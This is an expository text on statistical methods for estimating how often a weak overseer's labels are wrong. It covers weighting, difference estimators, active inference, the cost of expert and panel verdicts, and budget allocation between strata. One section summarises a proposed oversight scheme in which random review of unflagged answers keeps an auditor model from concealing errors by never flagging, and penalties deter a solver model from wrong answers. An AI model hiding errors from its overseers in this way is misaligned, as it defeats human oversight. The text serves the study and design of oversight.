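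Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, combined both kinds of probability in a study of cervical cancer screening in India. They gave 2,331 women three screening tests to find out how many cases of disease each test missed. They judged the tests against an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy of anything suspicious. To correct for verification bias, they picked about 20% of the women at random, 455 in all, for an immediate examination whatever their results. They asked the other women to return for an examination only if at least one test was positive. Of the 582 women asked to return, 326 did, so 781 had an examination. Some then refused a biopsy, which left 670 with complete results. The paper describes these 670 as women who accepted a biopsy, but its counts imply that most had a normal examination and needed none.

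The researchers divided the women into eight groups, one for each combination of test results. Working group by group, they weighted the 670 women with complete results to represent the 781 they had examined, and then weighted those 781 to represent all 2,331.

Only part of this chain was random. Gravitt and colleagues examined 304 of the 1,598 women whose tests were all negative, selected purely at random, so each represents about 5.3 women. Among women with a positive test, the second step also depended on who chose to come back. The first step depended on who accepted a biopsy. For both choices, the researchers had to assume that women who refused were as likely to have the disease as women in the same group who agreed.

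The data can't confirm that assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. When the examination showed a need for a biopsy, 53.5% of the women in the random group refused it, compared with 27.3% of those who had come back for a second visit. The women who returned were evidently more willing to undergo procedures, and they may have differed in health too. The researchers then extended the weights to all 5,603 women they had invited, more than half of whom had declined screening. Random selection doesn't support this step, and the researchers caution that the resulting disease estimates may be too high.

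The study also shows how much a single verdict with a large weight can affect an estimate. One of the 304 women with negative tests had a moderate precancerous lesion, so she represented at least five cases that every test had missed. Weighting lowered the estimated share of moderate or worse disease that the HPV test detects from 84.2% to 61.2%. Gravitt and colleagues suspect that some of the missed lesions were misdiagnoses, since two of the three that the HPV test missed were also negative for 37 types of the virus. They point out that weighting magnifies such mistakes. In the running example, one wrong verdict on an easy item adds or removes 20 estimated errors, so it may be worth getting a second opinion on the few easy items in the sample. Rechecking a random selection of the "correct" verdicts as well as the "wrong" ones avoids bias.

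### Starting from the cheap label

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator ignores the 9,400 items outside the sample, even though the user may have useful information about them. The *difference estimator* uses this information. Let Hᵢ be the verdict on item i and Gᵢ a cheap guess at that verdict, available for every item. For each item, the user calculates

Gᵢ + (Hᵢ − Gᵢ) ξᵢ / πᵢ

and adds up the results. Items outside the sample contribute their cheap guess. Items in the sample also contribute a weighted correction for the amount by which the guess was wrong.

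To estimate the average of the labels, such as the share of emails that are safe, the user can set G to the weak overseer's label. To estimate the overseer's error rate, H is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, and G has to be a guess at H. The overseer would always guess 0, since it gave each label as correct, and setting G to 0 everywhere turns the formula back into the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. G therefore helps only if it can differ from the overseer's guess.

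A bad guess G can't bias the result if the user fixed it without looking at the sampled verdicts. Since ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 over repeated draws, the expression averages Gᵢ + (Hᵢ − Gᵢ) = Hᵢ. If the user trains the guessing model on those verdicts and reuses them for the correction, the model will seem more accurate than it is and the correction will tend to be too small.

Suppose a third model reads the 2,000 hard items and flags 520 labels as wrong, of which 480 are wrong and 40 are right. A random sample of 200 would contain, on average, 12 wrong labels that the model missed and 4 correct ones that it flagged. The correction is (12 − 4) × 10 = 80, which brings 520 up to the true 600. The table compares this with flagging hard items by coin toss. In every row, the user makes the fixed-size draw and adds the 160 errors from the easy stratum as before.

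| Cheap guess for the hard items | Labels flagged | Average correction | Average estimate, whole list | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (G = 0) | 0 | +600 | 7.6% | 0.82 points |
| Third model | 520 | +80 | 7.6% | 0.66 points |
| Coin toss | 1,000 | −400 | 7.6% | 1.06 points |

With the third model's flags, 600 verdicts give as precise an estimate as nearly 900 without them. The coin toss leaves the average estimate at 7.6% but makes individual estimates less precise, because the verdicts now have to correct the noise the coin added.

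With a fixed-size draw, the guess helps in a stratum if H − G varies less than H does, or equivalently, if the variance of G is less than twice its covariance with H. A guess that is too high by the same amount for every item in the stratum does no harm, because the correction removes the excess exactly. To help, the guess must separate wrong labels from right ones *within* the stratum, since stratifying already provides the benefit of separating hard items from easy ones.

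*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for evaluating AI systems with a cheap rater and an expensive one. It recommends using the expensive rater for every item if the cheap rater's mean squared error exceeds the variance of the expensive ratings. The break-even point is slightly lower because the cheap ratings also cost something. The paper reports the largest savings on tasks where some examples are much harder than others.

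### Prediction-powered and active inference

Machine learning researchers have recently developed the same formula under other names. In *prediction-powered inference*, a model predicts every item's label, and a small random sample of trusted labels corrects the average prediction. Every item has the same chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, vary that chance so that more of the budget goes to items the model is unsure about. They note that their estimator is essentially one statisticians already used for missing data.

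For independent draws, they give the variance of the estimated average as

(1/n) × ( Var(H) + E[ (H − G)² (1/π − 1) ] ),

where n is the number of items on the list. The second part is small if π is high wherever the guess is likely to be badly wrong. The best π is proportional to the typical size of the guess's error, which nobody knows in advance, so they use the model's own uncertainty as a substitute. For a yes-or-no question to which the model gives probability p, their measure is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it has no idea.

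The first part, Var(H)/n, doesn't appear in the survey formulas above. It arises because Zrnic and Candès treat the list itself as a random sample from a wider source and estimate the average for that source. A user can leave it out when estimating the error rate of these particular 10,000 labels, but should include it when describing the process that produced them, provided that the list really is a random sample of what the process produces. With independent draws and no initial guesses at the verdicts, including it would raise the standard error in the running example from 0.92 to 0.96 points.

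Zrnic and Candès tested the method on data from opinion polls, a census and protein research. In one test they estimated Americans' average approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging after the 2020 election. They report that the method can require over 80% fewer labels than a simple random sample without a model. The saving comes partly from the predictions and partly from choosing which items to label. That choice can backfire, as in the election survey that Li and colleagues report. Zrnic and Candès had already proposed mixing in a uniform sampling rate to guard against this.

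They also describe a sequential version in which the model keeps learning from the verdicts. This relaxes the rule that sampling rates must not depend on verdicts. An item's rate may depend on all *earlier* verdicts, but the user must fix it, along with the guess G, before seeing that item's own verdict. Each item's contribution is still right on average, whatever happened before. The log has to record the π and G used at each step, since nobody can reconstruct them from the final model. To spread the budget over the whole list, the method compares the number of verdicts bought so far with an even pace and limits the next π accordingly. Its confidence intervals rely on large samples and on the model and the rates eventually stabilizing.

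*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from averages over single items to averages over pairs or small groups, such as how often a score puts two items in the right order. A pair can be corrected using both verdicts only if the draw selects both items. With independent draws, the probability of selecting both of two easy items in the running example is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so each such pair selected would represent 400 pairs. Good predictions and well-chosen sampling rates therefore matter even more than they do for a simple error rate.

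### Random review of unflagged answers

Developers can also use random review to train AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure with three participants. A *solver* model answers a question or declines to. An *auditor* model flags suspected errors. A more expensive *judge*, which may be a person or a debate between models, reviews every flagged answer and each unflagged one with probability ρ. The computer makes this random choice after the solver and auditor have finished, so neither model's output can depend on it.

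Random sampling gives every submitted answer at least a probability ρ of review. Without it, an auditor could hide every error by never flagging anything. If the judge finds an error that the auditor let through, training can penalize both models. Agarwal and colleagues also specify that nobody should record an unreviewed answer as verified.

Flagged answers have a π of 1 and unflagged ones a π of ρ, so the reviewed answers are not a representative sample. To estimate how well the system performs overall, Agarwal and colleagues use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives each reviewed answer a weight of 1 if it was flagged and 1/ρ if it was not. They warn that a small ρ makes the estimate unstable. If the flagged answers were the 2,000 hard items in the running example and ρ were 5%, the judge would review about 2,400 items, and the standard error would be 0.55 points. With ρ at 1%, the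 judge would review about 2,080 items, but the standard error would rise to 1.26 points, which is worse than the 0.92 points from independent draws that use about 600 verdicts. At that ρ, one review in five would find no errors among the easy items, and the estimate would be 6.0%.

For measurement alone, reviewing every flagged answer is therefore a poor use of the judge's time. But the verdicts also determine the rewards in training, which may justify the extra reviews. A low ρ also weakens the deterrent. If the auditor flags nothing in a wrong answer, deterring the solver takes a penalty of more than 1/ρ times what it gains from that answer, even with a perfect judge. That is 20 times the gain when ρ is 5% and 100 times when it is 1%. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure. Their experiments used coding problems, for which automated tests could check every answer.

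They also state that the estimate is unbiased only for the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the truth. If the judge passed one in ten of the wrong labels and made no other mistakes, the estimate in the running example would average 6.8% instead of 7.6%. A larger sample or better weights would not correct this, because the error is in the verdicts.

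## What an expert, panel or delayed verdict costs

More accurate verdicts usually cost more money or take longer. For each item in the sample, the user can ask one expert, have a panel settle it, or wait until events show whether the label was right. The user should choose the method for each kind of item before any verdicts arrive, because someone who chooses afterwards may seek a second opinion only on the answers they dislike.

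### One expert

The expert gets the item and any material needed to judge it, but not the weak overseer's label or confidence. They work out their own answer, write down their reasons and how sure they are, and log their time. Someone else then compares the answer with the label. The form needs a "can't tell" option, because otherwise an expert who can't decide has to guess, and nobody can later tell those guesses from real verdicts.

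Grading a short AI output is fairly cheap. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts either scored outputs against a rubric (a list of criteria) or chose the better of two. They made 3,069 judgments in about 242 hours, or roughly five minutes each. The study values that time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgment. It prices recruited annotators at $125 an hour and a partner firm's staff at $1,000, which implies that the firm's staff supplied about 9% of the hours and 43% of the value. The study encouraged experts to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, so items that need longer would cost more.

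For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing rubrics for testing medical AI. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average. At $100 an hour, that cost about $29.50, compared with two cents for a rubric written by a language model.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and that experts in neighboring specialties would take considerably longer. A less specialized physicist may therefore cost more per verdict despite a lower hourly rate.

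The table applies these figures to the 600 verdicts in the running example. The physics row assumes a full eight-hour day at $125 an hour.

| Task | Time per item | Cost per item | Cost of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading an AI output (*JudgmentBench*) | 5 minutes | $16 | $9,600 |
| Writing a clinical rubric (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*) | 18 minutes | $29.50 | $17,700 |
| Solving a physics problem (Chandra and colleagues) | 8 hours | $1,000 | $600,000 |

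Pay can also be far lower. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) paid 15 specialists in photography and AI-generated images about $10 an hour, or about $15,000 in total. It limited each specialist to 30 images a day to prevent fatigue, so one expert would need 20 working days to give 600 verdicts.

A budget should also cover preparation. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on accounting work. That total includes creating the tasks and refining the rubrics as well as preparing the correct answers.

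Experts make mistakes on hard items even when they wrote the questions. Chandra and colleagues compared AI agents' answers with solutions from the physicists who had contributed the problems. They first concluded that the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had failed several problems. After checking with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched the agent's answer. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50, and each uncorrected mistake would have lowered it by two percentage points. They also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible.

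They rechecked the answers they had marked wrong. This was reasonable because the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so a mistaken agent would seldom match a mistaken expert. With yes-or-no labels, when the expert and the overseer are both wrong about an item, their labels always match. Rechecking only the disagreements would miss all of these errors.

Experts are also inconsistent. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20%. Giving an expert a few items twice, some weeks apart, is a cheap way to measure how often they disagree with themselves.

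### What a 5% verdict error does to the estimate

An error rate of 5% is realistic for verdicts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents to look up the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). An expert forecaster carefully checked a random 100 and found four mistakes. The researchers estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

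Suppose the verdicts call a correct label wrong with probability a, and call a wrong label correct with probability b. If the true error rate is p, the measured rate will average

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With a and b both at 5%, this is 0.05 + 0.9p. The running example then looks like this:

| Stratum | True wrong labels | Average estimate with 5% verdict error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 600 | 640 |
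| Easy | 160 | 544 |
| Total | 760 (7.6%) | 1,184 (11.8%) |

Most of the distortion comes from the easy items, because nearly all of their labels are correct and the expert sometimes rejects a correct label by mistake. Among the 400 easy items in the sample, the expert would catch about 8 wrong labels and wrongly reject about 20 correct ones.

These errors can reverse a decision about the gate. If 2% of the labels it accepts are wrong, the measured rate will average 6.8%, and a user who tolerates 5% will reject a gate that meets that limit. Even a gate that accepted no wrong labels would appear to have an error rate of 5%.

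If the user knows a and b, they can reverse the formula:

p = (p′ − a) / (1 − a − b).

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. Here it turns 11.8% back into 7.6%, but the standard error rises from 0.82 to about 1.3 points. The result is also sensitive to a and b. Assuming 4% for both would give 8.5%, and assuming 6% would give 6.6%.

A second expert can help measure these rates. If two experts each err on 5% of items and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of items. The user can estimate the error rate from the observed disagreement, but the estimate will be too low if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

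Reducing the false alarms directly may be better. In the running example, the first expert would call about 91 of the 600 sampled labels wrong. Suppose a second expert reads those 91 without knowing the first verdict, and the user counts a label as wrong only if both experts say so. If their errors are independent, the estimate averages 7.1%. That is slightly too low, because both experts must now catch a wrong label for it to count, but it is much closer to the true rate than 11.8% and takes about 15% more readings.

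### A panel

Each member of a panel first reads the item and answers it alone. A coordinator then compares the answers, and the members discuss the item and try to agree on a verdict. The log should keep the first answers as well as the final one. If the members still disagree after a proper discussion, the coordinator should record the item as unresolved instead of forcing a verdict.

Raghu and colleagues describe this procedure for photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for eye damage caused by diabetes. For more than 20% of the images in the main dataset, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist. For a smaller and more reliable test set, three doctors graded each image independently, then discussed it and gave a single grade.

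A three-person panel costs less if the third person judges only the cases on which the first two disagree. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether AI-written reports met each of a list of criteria, 3,695 judgments in all. A third annotator settled the disagreements by checking the relevant passages. Agreement between the first two, corrected for chance, was 0.841.

Suppose each reader is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent. The first two readers are both wrong on 1% of items. They disagree on 18%, and the third reader settles a tenth of those wrongly, which adds 1.8%. The total error is 2.8%, the same as for a majority vote of three, but this method uses an average of 2.18 readings per item instead of three.

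At the clinicians' rate of $29.50 a reading, the cheaper version, which uses a third reader only when the first two disagree, costs about $65 an item if they disagree on a fifth of the items. Three full readings cost $88.50 an item, and a 15-minute discussion among all three readers adds $75. Three readings and a discussion for all 200 hard items in the sample would cost about $32,700, compared with $5,900 for one clinician's verdicts.

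Raghu and colleagues also trained models to predict where doctors would disagree. The models ranked images by how far individual grades would depart from the panel's grade, and did this about as well as a ranking based on grades from five doctors. A user could score the whole sample with such a model and reserve the panel for the items most likely to need it.

*Independent reading* matters because people may defer to whoever speaks first, especially someone senior, and because it lets the user measure agreement. *FinancialAuditBench* reports no agreement figure because the auditors developed much of their feedback together. Its answers may be very good, since a senior auditor reviewed them all, but it is unknown how often two auditors working separately would have reached them.

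The members should also not see the weak overseer's label. Checking a proposed answer is easier than producing one, but a checker can miss mistakes in a plausible answer. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders worked through business cases independently before they judged an automated grading system. They rated 96% of its grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the rank correlation between the automated scores and human partial-credit scores was only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. The two sets of scores use different scales, which may account for some of the gap. Still, finding a label acceptable is weak evidence that an expert would have given the same label.

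### Why shared errors limit a panel

Extra panel members, like extra AI judges, can't remove the errors that they all share. Suppose again that each member is wrong on 10% of items, but half of those errors come from items that mislead everyone:

| Members | Panel error, independent mistakes | Panel error, half the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

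The second panel's error rate cannot fall below 5%, however many members vote. Going from three members to five raises the cost of reading by two thirds but lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point.

Raghu and colleagues mention that individual doctors tend to grade eye damage too low, so the majority can be wrong in the same direction. Discussion can sometimes correct this if one member points out a feature the others missed.

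The AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used had a similar problem. Three agents based on the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, looked up each outcome. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, 100 to 102 times. The identical agents probably disagreed less because they make the same mistakes, not because they are more accurate.

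The three Gemini agents also missed questions that should have been annulled because the data needed to answer them didn't exist. The human expert annulled three of the 100 checked questions, which suggests about 45 in the full set. The Gemini agents would have annulled none. A fourth agent, based on a different model, annulled five, but it received only the 131 questions on which the first three had disagreed, so it could not correct a wrong answer they had agreed on.

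The user should therefore choose panel members who are likely to make different mistakes, such as experts from different schools of thought or models from different developers, even if some are a little weaker. The coordinator can also send a few randomly chosen unanimous items to an outsider, since mistakes that all the members made don't show up in the panel's records.

### Waiting for the outcome

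Some labels are predictions, such as "this borrower will repay within a year", which the user can check by waiting for the outcome. Before drawing the sample, the user writes down what counts as each outcome, which source will settle it, and a maturity date by which every possible outcome will be known. After that date, someone looks up the result for each sampled item.

Bosse and colleagues' expert needed a median of about 6 to 12 minutes to look up each question's outcome, using AI assistance but carefully verifying its output. Some complicated questions took much longer, up to 55 minutes, which raised the average to 13. At that average, 600 outcomes would take 130 hours. The researchers also had to wait for the outcomes. They wrote the questions around the start of October 2025 and resolved them in mid-January 2026.

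The hardest outcomes to confirm are often events that didn't happen. One question was whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. The Gemini agents got it wrong, because finding no search results about an obscure event doesn't show that it didn't happen. Sources can also fail. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of data needed for one question, and the specified source never published the figure for two others. Checking the source before the draw and saving a copy on the maturity date would prevent some of these losses.

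### Outcomes that arrive early

When verdicts are delayed, an error rate calculated from early outcomes can be too high or too low. Suppose the overseer has labelled 200 software updates as safe, meaning that they won't cause an outage within a year, but 60 of them will, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 30 have caused an outage, and the other 170 have no final outcome because they could still cause one. If the user counts only the final outcomes, all 30 labels are wrong and the error rate appears to be 100%. If the user counts the pending labels as correct, it appears to be 15%. The true rate is 30%, which the user can't measure until the year is over.

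Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured a milder form of this problem on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The data contained 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events with known outcomes. For 35 of these events, the scheduled resolution date was after Lehmann collected the data, so they were included only because they had already happened. Events that could still happen but hadn't yet were missing because they had no outcome.

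These 35 events were only 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the observed frequency of events, given the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Including such events makes forecasters seem to underestimate how often things happen, even if their probabilities are right. Lehmann demonstrated this with a simulated forecaster whose probabilities were all exactly right. Its forecasts appeared too low at every point before the last scheduled date, and correct once all the dates had passed.

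Early outcomes of this kind make a weak overseer look better than it is if it predicts an event, and worse if it predicts no event. In the software example, every early outcome was a mistake.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that early-resolving questions made up at least 3.8% of one dataset used to test AI forecasters and 10% of another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the evaluation. Lehmann likewise recommends leaving out early outcomes or waiting.

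The user should therefore draw the sample from all the predictions, whether or not they have outcomes yet, and follow each sampled item until its maturity date. The user should log any outcome that arrives early but leave it out of the estimate until that date. If the items have different maturity dates, the user can report the error rate for the short-term predictions first, but should not present it as the rate for the whole list.

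Lehmann suggests another way to get earlier results, by asking for a probability for each period instead of one for the whole term. A user who asks the overseer for the risk of an outage in each month can check the first six months' predictions after six months. This still doesn't show how good the later predictions are.

If a verdict takes a year, the user may also have replaced the overseer by the time it arrives. The new version could label old items whose outcomes are already known, but Paleka and colleagues show that those outcomes leak easily. A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff, and a search engine restricted to old pages can return pages that have since been updated. In either case, the overseer may repeat an outcome it has seen instead of predicting it.

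### Machine-checked proofs are getting cheaper

The work needed to reach a verdict can also fall quickly. For a claim in mathematics or about a computer program, the most reliable verdict is usually a formal proof in a language such as Lean, whose checker tests every logical step. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes an estimate from 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory took six years.

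That theorem is one step in the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a machine-checked version of the whole classification. Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days. At 40 hours a page, one person would have needed 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work. Mathematicians had expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, but SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's agents completed it in 11 days.

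Proofs about software have also become more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work has historically taken experts years. A proof may now be a realistic alternative to an expert's opinion for some labels about code.

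A proof settles only the exact statement it proves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 specific test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment. They would settle the label "this test program can't crash on such inputs", but not "this library is secure".

People therefore still have to check that the formal statement matches the question, and this can take longer than checking the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that runs to about 17 million lines of code. The organization that develops Lean confirmed it the day after the announcement. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part of the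 Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Five physicists had to confirm that the formal version corresponded to the problem, and they declared themselves satisfied on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The check didn't require them to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, and they didn't claim that they did.

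Formal proofs also catch errors that experts have missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems. They avoided the problem by using a different argument.

Some verdicts have become cheaper even without a formal proof. The GPT-6 Astra agent in *TheoPhysEval* cost an average of $2.33 per problem, while a day of a physicist's time costs perhaps $1,000. A model like this could serve as one reader on a panel, with an expert settling disagreements. But one failure in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, and the model may make the same mistakes as the weak overseer, especially if the same company made both.

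The user should therefore check prices again before each draw. Suppose that proofs can cheaply settle 500 of the 2,000 hard items. The user moves those items into a separate stratum and verifies all of them, so each has a weight of 1. The 200 expert verdicts then cover the other 1,500 hard items, and each verdict represents 7.5 items instead of 10. The best use of any money saved depends on the error rates and costs in each stratum, which the next section discusses.

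Only a proof of the opposite shows that a label is wrong, because a proof attempt can also fail when the claim is true but hard to prove. Before the draw, the user should return items whose proof attempts failed to the group that experts sample from. Dropping them would leave only the items that were easy to prove, which would bring back easy-case selection bias.

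## Dividing a verification budget between easy and hard items

So far the running example has assumed that all verdicts cost the same. Suppose a hard item needs a panel and costs $400, while one person can settle an easy item in a few minutes for $5. The 200 hard verdicts then cost $80,000, the 400 easy ones cost $2,000, and the standard error is 0.82 points. The user can get a more precise estimate for the same $82,000 by dividing it differently.

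### The allocation rule

In a stratified draw, sample sizes affect the variance only through the sum Σₕ Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ, where Nₕ is the size of stratum h, nₕ the number of items drawn from it and Sₕ its standard deviation. Kadane shows in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (2005) that an extra verdict, which raises a stratum's sample from j − 1 to j items, lowers the variance by Nₕ²Sₕ²/(j(j − 1)). In a large sample, this is close to Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². Dividing the reduction by cₕ, the cost of a verdict in that stratum, gives the reduction per dollar.

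If one stratum offers a larger gain per dollar than another, the user should move money into it. Each further verdict there helps less than the one before, so the gains eventually become equal. Setting Nₕ²Sₕ²/(cₕnₕ²) to the same value in every stratum and solving for nₕ gives

nₕ ∝ NₕSₕ / √cₕ.

For a total budget C, the sample sizes are

nₕ = C × (NₕSₕ / √cₕ) / Σⱼ NⱼSⱼ√cⱼ.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, although Kadane notes that others had found the result as early as 1883.

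In the running example, S is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458 for hard items and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for easy ones. The rule gives 2,000 × 0.458/√400 = 45.8 for the hard stratum and 8,000 × 0.14/√5 = 501 for the easy one, so the user should buy about 11 easy verdicts for every hard one. An $82,000 budget covers about 180 hard verdicts and 1,970 easy ones, which lowers the standard error from 0.82 to 0.69 points. Keeping the standard error at 0.82 would cost about $59,000.

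Hard items contain most of the errors, but checking fewer of them makes the estimated number of wrong labels more precise because the money can go to easy items. Giving up 20 hard verdicts frees $8,000, which pays for almost 1,600 easy ones. Losing the hard verdicts adds about 470 to the variance of the estimate, and the extra easy verdicts remove about 2,500. The original plan spent 2.4% of the money on easy items, which caused 44% of the variance. Under the new plan, an easy item has a 25% chance of selection and a hard item 9%.

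This assumes that the $5 verdicts are accurate. If the reviewer giving them wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels, that adds about 78 false errors to the estimate, or 0.8 points, which is more than the standard error. The user may then do better to buy fewer easy verdicts and pay more for each.

The price difference accounts for most of the gain. If every verdict cost the same, the best split of 600 verdicts would be 270 hard and 330 easy, which would lower the standard error only from 0.82 to 0.80 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports similarly modest savings when people check an AI judge's ratings. Using a different sampling rate in each of two strata cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. The largest reduction occurred when the judge's ratings explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other.

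### Allocating before the error rates are known

The rule needs each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the error rate the user is trying to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore calls the ideal split an oracle allocation and notes that nobody can apply it directly before an audit. The user has to rely on a guess, results from an earlier batch or a small pilot sample.

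A rough guess is usually good enough. Kadane notes that the variance changes little when the sample sizes are slightly off from the best ones, and in the running example even a badly wrong guess does limited harm. The first four plans in the table each cost about $82,000, but each divides the money according to a different guess. The last column shows the standard error when the true error rates are 30% and 2%.

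| Guessed error rates (hard, easy) | Hard verdicts | Easy verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 2% (correct) | 180 | 1,970 | 0.69 points |
| 50%, 5% | 172 | 2,675 | 0.69 points |
| 30%, 0.5% | 192 | 1,056 | 0.71 points |
| 50%, 50% | 142 | 5,068 | 0.75 points |
| Original plan | 200 | 400 | 0.82 points |

A user with no information might guess an error rate of 50% in both strata, because that makes both standard deviations as large as possible. This guess still works better than the original plan. Guessing an error rate of zero for a stratum is a mistake, because the rule then assigns it no verdicts.

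Costs can be uncertain too. Kadane developed his method for an audit of a government database, in which staff had to find the paper record behind each sampled entry. He could guess how much harder the search would be in one stratum than in another, but the overall cost could easily have been twice or half what he expected. He puts the items of each stratum in random order, then merges the lists into one, always adding the item with the largest gain per dollar. The team works down the list until the money runs out. Wherever it stops, no other plan costing the same or less would have given a lower variance.

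In the running example, such a list would have about 11 easy items after each hard one. If panels turned out to cost $800 and easy verdicts $10, the user would get about half as far down the list and still have the best split for the money. The decision to stop must not depend on the verdicts, and nobody should look ahead at the next items. Kadane also leaves aside cases in which an error costs more to investigate than a correct entry. This is quite likely with labels, since confirming a suspected mistake often takes longer. The budget would then run out sooner when errors are common, which makes the stopping point depend on the results, so it is safer to fix the sample sizes in advance.

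### When the hard items are the target

A user may care more about the error rate among hard items than about the overall rate, for instance when deciding whether to discard all the hard labels. Easy verdicts contribute nothing to that estimate, so the whole budget is best spent on hard items. The $82,000 pays for 205 hard verdicts, which give a standard error of 3.0 points around a rate of 30%. The plan with 180 hard verdicts gives a slightly larger standard error, 3.3 points, but estimates the overall rate much better, so a user who wants both figures can reasonably keep it. Reducing the standard error for hard items to 1.5 points would take about 640 hard verdicts, or $255,000.

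The best sampling rates for estimating one quantity can make the estimate of another less precise than if everyone were sampled at the same rate, as Wang, Wang and Miao (2023) point out in *A Maximin Optimal Approach for Sampling Designs in Two-phase Studies*. They propose choosing rates that, under mild conditions, make the estimate of every quantity of interest more precise than it would be with uniform sampling. Their method needs a pilot sample to estimate how much each quantity varies.

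Verifying every hard item would cost $800,000 and eliminate the sampling error in that stratum. But if the user spent only another $2,000 to verify 400 easy items, sampling error in the easy stratum would still leave a standard error of 0.55 points for the whole list. That is not much better than the 0.69 points the user could get for a tenth of the money.

With $802,000, the allocation rule gives a sample of about 19,000 easy items, but there are only 8,000. In this case, Kadane says to verify the whole stratum and apply the rule again to the rest. Checking every easy item costs $40,000, and the remaining $762,000 pays for 1,905 of the 2,000 hard items. The standard error is then about 0.05 points. Even a user who can afford to check nearly everything should therefore check all the easy items and leave out a few hard ones, chosen at random.

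### How many unsettled items to follow up

The budget also has to cover any second attempt at items that the first attempt failed to settle. In the Hansen-Hurwitz design, the user follows up a random fraction, 1/k, of those items. Carlson, in *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World* (2015), gives the formula for the best k:

k = √( C₂ × RR₁ / (C₀ + C₁ × RR₁) ).

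C₀ is the cost of attempting an item in the first phase, whether or not the attempt succeeds. C₁ is the additional cost of each item settled in the first phase, C₂ is the cost of each item settled in the second, and RR₁ is the share of items that the first phase settles.

The formula balances two expenses. A large k means fewer expensive follow-ups, but each one then represents more items, and such unequal weights make the estimate less precise. To restore the precision, the user has to enlarge the first phase. If the first phase covers M items, the result is as precise as M/(RR₁ + (1 − RR₁)k) equally weighted verdicts would be, assuming that every follow-up succeeds. The total cost is M(C₀ + C₁RR₁ + C₂(1 − RR₁)/k). The cost per equally weighted verdict is the product

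(RR₁ + (1 − RR₁)k) × (C₀ + C₁RR₁ + C₂(1 − RR₁)/k).

Multiplying this out leaves one term proportional to k and one proportional to 1/k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula.

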